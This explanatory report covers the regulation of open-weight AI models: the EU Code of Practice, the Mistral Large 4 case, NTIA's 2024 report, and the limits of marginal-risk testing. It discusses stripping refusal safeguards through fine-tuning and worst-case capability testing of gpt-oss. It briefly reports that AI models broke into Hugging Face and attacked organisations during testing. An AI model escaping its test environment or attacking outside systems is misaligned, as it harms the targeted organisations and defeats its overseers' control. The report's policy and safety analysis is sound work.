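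Testers also have to assume more capable attackers. Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The developer must leave a safety margin for the possibility that people disable the safeguards. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out everything it can do. The result with safeguards describes what most users of a hosted model will get, but a cautious developer of an open model would base its decision on the fully elicited result.

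The duty to mitigate risk changes in a similar way. The Code gives eight examples of safeguards, and few of them survive publication intact:

- Removing dangerous material from the training data leaves less for an attacker to recover, although the attacker can still train the model on that material.
- Training the model to refuse requests protects against casual misuse, but further fine-tuning can undo it.
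- Filters on what goes into and comes out of the model protect only the services that choose to run them.
- Staged access works until the developer publishes the weights. The Code specifically mentions keeping the weights private at first.

Measure 4.2 of the Code matters most for open release because it lets a signatory go ahead only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must take whatever steps are needed, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. So if the risks would be unacceptable without the model's safeguards, and the developer expects people to remove them, keeping the weights private is the decision consistent with the measure. The EU does not ban the open release of systemic-risk models, but following the Code could lead a company to keep a particular model's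 weights private.

The Act's rules on modified copies make this first decision even more important. Under the Commission's guide, a modifier counts as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes an uncensored copy will usually have no Article 55 duties, and the only risk assessment will be the one the original developer made before release.

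### Monitoring and incident reports

When the Code came out, Özcan and colleagues wrote that it steers developers of open models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the models, because monitoring open models is difficult. That describes the emphasis reasonably well, but the Code still requires signatories to monitor their models after release. Its suggested methods include watching software repositories, public forums, social media and known malware for signs of how people use the model. A developer can do all of this without seeing anyone's requests to the model. It can also collect user feedback and pay people who find faults.

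These methods find what people discuss or leave behind in public, so they won't find a competent attacker who runs the model on a private computer. If the developer also sells access through its own service, the Code requires it to monitor the model there, which gives the developer a partial view of how customers use the same weights.

Open release makes one part of monitoring easier. Under the Code, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, and a public download counts. Evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may have kept private.

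The third Article 55 duty is to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The Code's deadlines are short, with two days for an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But the developer can report an incident only if it knows its model was involved. If a criminal group attacks a power company with a renamed, fine-tuned copy, the developer may learn of it only from the news, or not at all. Even if it finds out, it can mostly just issue warnings and make the next version safer.

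### Security and comparison with other models

The fourth duty, cybersecurity, mostly ends when the developer publishes the weights. Under the Code, a signatory has to protect a model against theft until it deletes the weights or makes them public. This is sensible, since anyone can download published weights. Until then the duty applies in full, because a thief could otherwise get the model before the developer had finished testing it.

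The Code also exempts developers from the security commitment if their model is less capable than a model whose weights are public. This helps closed developers more than open ones. Each time someone publishes a stronger open model, the Code stops requiring the developers of some closed models to secure them.

A further concession lets developers skip some outside evaluation if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. They have to show comparable test results and similar features, such as the same architecture. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* points out that developers normally have this information only about their own models and open ones. Developers across the industry can therefore save work by comparing their models with an open one, while usually only the owner of a closed model can use it this way.

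A developer would probably have trouble using its own hosted model as the comparison for an open release. The two models might score the same on every test, but users could remove the safeguards only from the open one.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is a recent European test of these rules. Mistral opened a preview of the model through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which roughly 52 billion are active for each token.

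Mistral Large 4 has a modified MIT licence. Anyone may retrain the model and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Under the Commission's guidelines, that restriction appears to disqualify Large 4 from the open-source exemption whatever its level of risk. The systemic-risk designation would still decide whether Mistral has Article 55 duties.

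According to news.at, Mistral's documents do not state how Large 4 is classified in the EU. Mistral's page for the model gives its price and features but not its training computation. The official summary of training content is unlikely to settle the matter either. In Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for a smaller model, the largest option for the amount of text is "More than 10 trillions tokens". Large 4 would cross the threshold at around 32 trillion tokens, so ticking that box would not show whether it had done so.

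The hardware is a better clue to the training compute. Mistral trained the model for two months on about 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, or 3,800, according to ANI's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. Running 3,800 chips for 60 days gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. To reach 10²⁵ operations, each chip would have to average 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a fifth of its theoretical maximum in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large training runs often reach 30 to 40% of the maximum, which would put Large 4 at 1.5 to 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

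Large 4 therefore probably crossed the threshold, but this is far from certain. At those rates Mistral would have used 47 to 63 trillion tokens, a very large training set, and mixture-of-experts models often use chips less efficiently. However, Mistral was still training the model when it launched the preview, and that further training counts towards the total.

If the model is above the threshold, the relevant date for most of Mistral's duties is 6 October, because offering a model through an API already places it on the market. Özcan and colleagues noted reports that Mistral had committed to the Code. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before launch, but they don't always have to publish even a summary. The lack of a public statement is therefore no evidence that Mistral broke the rules, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether Mistral, Europe's leading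 open-weight developer, considers its largest model a systemic risk.

Mistral has published more about safety, particularly cyberattacks. It reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests related to cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. It admits that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. Between the preview and the release of the weights, it tested the model with security companies, vetted partners and public authorities. This testing resembles the staged access that the Code recommends.

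The refusal rate applies to the model as Mistral released it. The licence lets anyone train the model further, so under Measure 5.1 the refusal rate after hostile fine-tuning would matter at least as much. The model's underlying ability is considerable. Artificial Analysis reported that Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and repairing real software flaws, higher than the Chinese open models in its comparison.

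That result also shows how hard the Code's comparisons are to apply. The exemption from the duty to guard against theft depends on whether a model's capabilities are "inferior", but a model can be inferior overall and still lead in the ability that worries regulators most. In the 23 days before Mistral published the weights, several open models outscored Large 4 on general ability, which might have exempted Mistral. On this cyber test, however, Large 4 was ahead of them.

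### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates them to 24 August. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday.

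According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 companies received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent companies guidance on how to arrange outside evaluations. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content, which is required even under the open-source exemption.

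Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received the requests, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October. She did not name the Chinese companies or say which questions they got. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the AI Office has very probably questioned at least one foreign developer of open models. There is no public evidence yet that such a developer has answered in full, or that the Commission has tested whether one complies with Article 55.

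If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Open models are the easiest to evaluate because officials can download them without the developer's cooperation. They are harder to restrict than closed models because, even if the Commission ordered a developer to stop offering the files in Europe, it would have to deal separately with other hosts and with companies that already had copies. European businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer, which could reveal problems with a foreign open model even if the developer ignores EU regulators.

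The most advanced cases concern closed models. In December 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. The Act exempts some research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

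## What did the 2024 US report on open model weights conclude?

In July 2024 NTIA, the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, recommended not restricting open-weight models for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. NTIA wanted the government to watch for particular dangers and act if one became serious enough, whereas the EU had chosen a fixed compute threshold in advance.

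### The order and the consultation

President Biden commissioned the report in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public through NTIA and then report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with "widely available" weights. On 26 February 2024, NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It gave people a month to reply and received 332 comments.

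NTIA's questions fell into nine groups. It asked how many people must have a model's weights before the weights count as widely available, suggesting 10,000 or a million as possible answers. It asked how long open models take to match closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of published weights, and whether some forms of access balance benefit and risk better than others. It also asked whether the order's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would remain useful.

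The order limited the study to "dual-use foundation models", which are trained on broad data, usable for many purposes and contain at least tens of billions of weights. To qualify, a model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

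NTIA set the cut-off at ten billion weights and admitted that this was a poor guide to capability. Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama 3 beat the older 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. Most image generators also fell below the cut-off, although they supplied the clearest evidence of harm.

### The marginal-risk test

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing the weights adds to what people could already do. Commenters generally agreed with this approach. A risk had to pass three comparisons to count:

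- It had to be greater for models with public weights than for similar models without them.
- It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
- It had to come from future releases, over and above the models whose weights were already public.

The first comparison excludes risks common to all AI. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice whether or not people can download it, banning the publication of its weights would not fix the problem. NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. The third comparison matters mainly for policies that would stop publication, since nobody can recall weights already downloaded.

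An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 2.0% chance of happening in any given year, with the tools attackers already have. A developer then publishes the weights of a new model, and the chance rises to 2.3%. The marginal risk is:

2.3% − 2.0% = 0.3 percentage points

The original 2.0% does not count against the release, because that risk would exist anyway. If the attack would cause $10 billion of damage, the release adds 0.003 × $10 billion, or $30 million, to the expected damage each year. A government would weigh that against what the release is worth to researchers, businesses and people defending against attacks. If attackers could already get the same help from a hosted version of the model, the chance would have been 2.3% before publication and the marginal risk would be zero. Any remedy would then have to cover closed models too.

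NTIA did not estimate figures like these for any real model and considered doing so extremely difficult. It warned that even when marginal risk is low, the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The third comparison is also difficult because each release changes the baseline for the next.

### Public safety

NTIA reported in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It thought this might change as models improved at multi-step reasoning or learned from specialised data. Even then, design might not be the hardest part of making a weapon, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA could not determine how much easier it would be to strip the safeguards from an open model than to trick a closed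 one.

The evidence on cyberattacks was mixed. Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal login details, but criminals could already download effective hacking tools for free and might not bother to switch. In the short term, NTIA expected open models to help attackers most with phishing and similar deception. Defenders also benefited because they could adapt open models to detect threats.

Open models have since become much better at hacking, which makes NTIA's emphasis on phishing look dated. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The model completed every step in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network had no active defenders, so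 the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

### Geopolitics

In 2024 many American open models were better than most closed models developed abroad. NTIA worried that China and other "countries of concern" could build on them for military and intelligence work and so get around US controls on advanced chips. But if allies and developing countries adopted American open models, the United States would have more influence over AI standards, and those countries might rely less on Chinese models.

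The best evidence NTIA had on misuse by foreign states could support either side. OpenAI told the agency that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because it hosted the model. NTIA pointed out that those hackers had chosen a closed model even though open ones were available. It concluded that nobody knew how much open American weights added to other countries' military research.

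The assumption that American open models were ahead later became outdated. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. A restriction on American weights would not have applied to GLM-5.2.

### Society

NTIA's firmest finding was that open models had increased the marginal risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without the subject's consent, compared with closed models and older technology. Realistic fakes had previously taken time and considerable skill with photo-editing software. With an open model, a person needed only a set of pictures for fine-tuning, while the company behind a closed model could block requests for such images. Researchers had documented large increases in this material, and NTIA found that its volume threatened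 to overwhelm police and online platforms.

But most of the models responsible were outside the study's scope. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's main examples, has 860 million weights, less than a tenth of the ten-billion cut-off. Restricting only the models covered by the president's order would therefore have missed the harm with the strongest evidence.

NTIA thought the open models covered by the order might not add much to the problem of political fakes, because closed tools could already produce them. A January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden used a proprietary voice-cloning system. Experts disagreed about the effect on disinformation, since some thought the hard part is distributing false stories, not writing them. NTIA also called for more research on discrimination. Open weights let users remove a model's protections against bias, but they also let more people test for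 it.

### Competition and research

NTIA expected open weights to help companies that build products on top of models more than companies that want to train their own. Few organisations can afford the hardware to train a leading model. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. Publishing weights might make the market look more competitive than it was if the same few companies still controlled the chips and the specialists.

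NTIA found that open weights had real benefits for research but could not tell how large they were. Llama 2's open weights had already supported work on training models with human feedback. But researchers also needed computing power and often training data, which publishing the weights did not give them.

### The recommendation

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and leaving open release alone or promoting it. It chose monitoring, concluding that the government should not restrict the weights of dual-use foundation models "at this time" but should keep the option to restrict some classes of model later.

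The monitoring programme had three steps. The first was to collect evidence through research, testing and audits, which the government could make compulsory where it had the authority. NTIA wanted these audits to include closed models, because what the best closed models can do is a good indication of what open ones will do later. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights.

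The second step was to evaluate the evidence. For each risk, the government would choose indicators, set a threshold for each and list possible responses in advance. One important indicator was the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that period. NTIA also suggested tracking how many people use a model, what data it was trained on and how well it performs particular tasks.

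The third step was to act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The government could ban a model's distribution altogether, or allow public access only through a hosted service. NTIA thought such measures should require significant evidence. In many cases, it expected other measures to work better, such as tighter control of dangerous materials, stronger email filters or better moderation on social media.

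An appendix used a grid to show how this might work for a weapon that a person could build with a model's help. The two indicators were the education the person would need, from that of an average adult up to a doctorate, and how hard the materials were to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon using materials from a supplier with no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the same person needed heavily regulated materials, officials would do nothing. But if an average adult could build it even with heavily regulated materials, the only option listed was to restrict the models. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists.

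### Arguments for and against waiting

Opponents argued in the consultation that restrictions would slow safety research, drive talent to other countries, and achieve little if foreign developers kept publishing. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. GitHub, the software-hosting company, added that most files posted online remain obscure, so governments could concentrate on the platforms that make a model popular. In its conclusion, NTIA gave the opponents most of what they wanted, including support for subsidies.

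Supporters of restrictions argued that limits could keep biological design tools and advanced models away from terrorists and hostile states. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, stressed that release cannot be undone and that developers have difficulty monitoring what happens afterward. NTIA accepted both points but did not think they justified restrictions yet.

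NTIA acknowledged that if the government waited for evidence, proof of a serious risk might come too late, after developers had released the models that caused it. It also argued that a ban would prevent the government from gathering the evidence it needed. That argument is stronger for benefits than for dangers, because officials can learn how useful open models are only if people can use them, but they can test for dangerous abilities on closed models first, as NTIA itself recommended. NTIA's advice was reasonable given what was known in 2024, provided that somebody monitored the risks. However, NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of them or respond to them.

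### What became of the monitoring programme

No agency appears to have adopted the programme as NTIA designed it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, during his first week back in office. NTIA had expected the AI Safety Institute to test leading models. Trump's administration renamed the institute CAISI that June. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the centre's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and looking for hidden weaknesses in them.

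CAISI then did some of the work NTIA had proposed, though for a different purpose. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* explains that CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025 as part of Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026.

These evaluations come closest to NTIA's plan when they measure how far behind the Chinese models are. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a statistical method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from right and wrong answers. CAISI then looks for the date when leading American models had the same estimated ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, about the level GPT-5 had reached eight months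 earlier, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

Two other groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reports the British institute's results. The research group Epoch AI published Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In the table, each lag starts at the release of the closed model that the open one matched.

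| Open-weight model | Tester | Ability tested | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
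| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | Leading closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

For most of 2025 the British institute had estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to ten months. NTIA published its report nine months after the executive order, which is longer than any lag in the table. A government that started a similar inquiry when a closed model gained a dangerous ability would probably finish after an open model had caught up.

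The trend is less certain than the size of the gap. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation showed American models pulling further ahead of Chinese ones, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included private ones that developers could not have trained for, so it probably did not select tests to make DeepSeek look bad. Its charts compare countries rather than release modes, so they measure the policymaking runway only because the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

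A lag in ability is also only part of marginal risk. CAISI turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker open model that complies than from a stronger hosted one that refuses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks on developing software attacks. CAISI's published evaluations do not estimate how much more likely an attack becomes, or weigh that against the benefits of release.

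The test of Kimi K3 came closest to the pre-release testing that NTIA wanted. Moonshot first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to release the weights by 27 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. But neither body had set a threshold at which it would advise against release, so the results did not lead to any particular action.

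This partial monitoring has since become less visible. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results are dated July, so the halt either came later or did not at first cover Chinese models. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

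The centre still helps to develop tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published 600 chemistry questions that it had created with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions measure how much a model helps with chemistry that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. NTIA would have called this an indicator, but the government has not published a threshold for it.

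## Does marginal risk work as a test when each release changes the comparison?

Five months before NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a method for doing so. The method works reasonably well for a single release. Over a long series, however, every model can pass while the total risk keeps rising, unless the people applying the method choose the baseline carefully.

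### Six steps for assessing a threat

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their approach from computer security. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
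5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In phishing, for example, criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. A language model can write a convincing email, but so can a criminal, and spam filters catch many of them either way. An open model adds to the risk only if it helps criminals get more emails past the filters.

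Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse. Six were incomplete, and four of those, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence for the fourth step. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models have made the world more dangerous. They also thought the gaps explained why the debate was so contentious, since researchers who disagreed had often examined different steps.

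They then tried the method on two threats. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. For fake intimate images of real people, they judged it to be considerable, with no good defence in sight. Their judgment about security software assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models would not give attackers the advantage. Both assumptions are less safe for the open models of 2026 than for those of early 2024.

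The method does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits, or count what people lose when a developer keeps a model private. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

The second step is to assess the risk that would exist without *any* open models, so that step alone does not allow one open release to be used to excuse the next. But Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparisons with closed models and other reference points, and NTIA chose to count only the risk a new release would add to that from weights already public.

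Government-commissioned scientific assessments have become more guarded about the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness, but added that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable and keep to that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* called marginal risk "one approach" and warned that it is complex in practice because a model's effects depend heavily on context. Both reports raise the problem of repeated releases.

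### How ten acceptable releases add up

In the invented example used earlier, an open release raised the yearly chance of an attack from 2.0% to 2.3%. A regulator that accepts any release adding less than 0.5 percentage points to the current risk would pass this model, and 2.3% would become the new baseline. If the next model is slightly better and raises the chance to 2.6%, it would pass too.

| Release | Chance of attack afterwards | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original state |
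|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1st | 2.3% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 2nd | 2.6% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 5th | 3.5% | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 10th | 5.0% | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |

All ten releases pass, and together they add 3 percentage points. If the attack would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected damage has risen from $200 million to $500 million a year. The regulator would have rejected a single model that added that much risk. A developer could exploit the rule by splitting one large improvement into several small releases.

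The result is worse if the regulator limits the relative increase in risk. The first release raised the risk by 15%. If every release could raise the current risk by 15%, the tenth could add about 1.1 percentage points, bringing the chance of an attack to 8.1%. This is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. It calls comparing an open release with the developer's previous one "a slippery slope". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, but recommends measuring it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

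The objection assumes that each release gives attackers some help they could not already get, and that this help lasts. The second assumption holds almost by definition for published weights. The first is a question of fact, and the answer will differ between a model that leads the field and one that only catches up.

### A fixed baseline

The simplest reply is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used.

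A pre-AI baseline shows the accumulation from the start, because the second release in the table already counts as adding 0.6 points and fails the 0.5-point rule. But if an eleventh model were exactly as capable as the tenth, the regulator would attribute 3 points of risk to it, although blocking it might prevent almost none of that risk.

A pre-AI baseline also becomes harder to measure. Researchers often estimate marginal risk with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others have only web search. Search engines now show AI-written answers, so the second group also gets help from AI unless the researchers take steps to prevent it.

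### A cap on the total

A regulator could instead cap the total risk, which is roughly what a stable threshold means in the 2025 safety report. With a 4% cap in the example, the regulator would allow six releases and block the seventh.

A cap on total risk fully solves the problem of small increases adding up, but someone has to estimate the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. Comparing two models is much easier, which is a large part of marginal risk's appeal. A cap is also unfair to latecomers. If six developers have already used up the allowed risk, a seventh loses out even if its model is the most useful and has the best safeguards.

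Tse and colleagues propose a looser version, in which developers would suspend a release that crosses a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome in an area such as biological or cyber attacks. Developers would also periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Tse and colleagues tie the line to how well society can absorb the harm, so better defences could allow further releases.

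Part of their framework still has a moving baseline, however. They recommend the most intensive testing when an open model exceeds the best closed ones, and only light measures when it is well below them. As closed models improve, open models with the same abilities would get less and less testing, though they would be just as dangerous. They would have to rely on the red lines to catch what the lighter testing missed, but a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a red line without testing it properly.

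### "It is already out there"

The third reply is that withholding a model achieves nothing if people can already download an equal one. This is true for at least some kinds of misuse when the models are exactly equal, and it is the best argument against a strict fixed baseline. But it doesn't answer the repeated-release objection, because the ten models in the table are not equal. The reply excuses a developer only for matching the best public model, not for exceeding it.

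Even between equals, the argument needs more than it seems to. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same when a company relaxes its safeguards to match a competitor's:

- Bad actors must know about the competitor's model and what it can do.
- They must be able to switch to it easily, which may not be so if it is an open model that needs expensive hardware.
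- They must gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this one is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

Accidents are different again. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms additional people.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the idea of marginal risk with an analogy. A laboratory works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. It then learns of another laboratory that is just as careless. The second laboratory's carelessness obviously doesn't make the first's acceptable, but a correct marginal-risk test would lead to the same conclusion. With both laboratories operating, the monthly chance of a pandemic is almost 2%, so each adds nearly as much risk as it would alone. The analogy is a good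 objection to using marginal risk as an excuse, but not to the calculation itself.

Calculating marginal risk is misleading when several parties could each cause the same disaster. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of causing it. The total risk is 87.5%, and it would still be 75% if any one of them stopped. Each can truthfully say that stopping would cut the risk by only 12.5 percentage points, but if all three stopped, there would be no risk. The author argues similarly in the comments on *marginal risk is bs* that one developer's marginal risk can be far smaller than its share of the total.

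Companies have already written this reasoning into their policies. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. If every company followed that rule, the least careful one would set the minimum standard for the rest.

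That standard could be very low. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considered too dangerous to open. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies may also include models they expect from competitors in the comparison, each could justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most detailed public attempt to measure a release against other models in August 2025, when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their unmodified models refused harmful requests.

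The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as they could make them in biology and in hacking. They compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

OpenAI also had a fixed threshold. Its internal rules define "High" capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

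| Area | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking | Lower on every test that separated them | Not compared |

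The extra training made little difference in hacking. The researchers gave the models five simulated computer networks to attack, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded against any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

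The comparison with open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers improved only their own model and so underestimated what an attacker could get from the others. The comparison with o3 may have understated it. In biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests as a stand-in for what a determined person could extract from the public version. If o3's safeguards blocked some of that help, the public had less available than the researchers assumed, and the marginal risk of gpt-oss was higher.

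Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised OpenAI's approach for relying on "a moving target" and on internal rules, without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests. The criticism is right about oversight, since SecureBio helped with the testing but had no power to stop the release. It is only half right about the target, because the baseline of open models kept moving while the "High" level stayed fixed, at least until OpenAI chose to change it. By then OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If the researchers had only compared gpt-oss with the most capable model on the market, the result would have looked more reassuring but been less informative.

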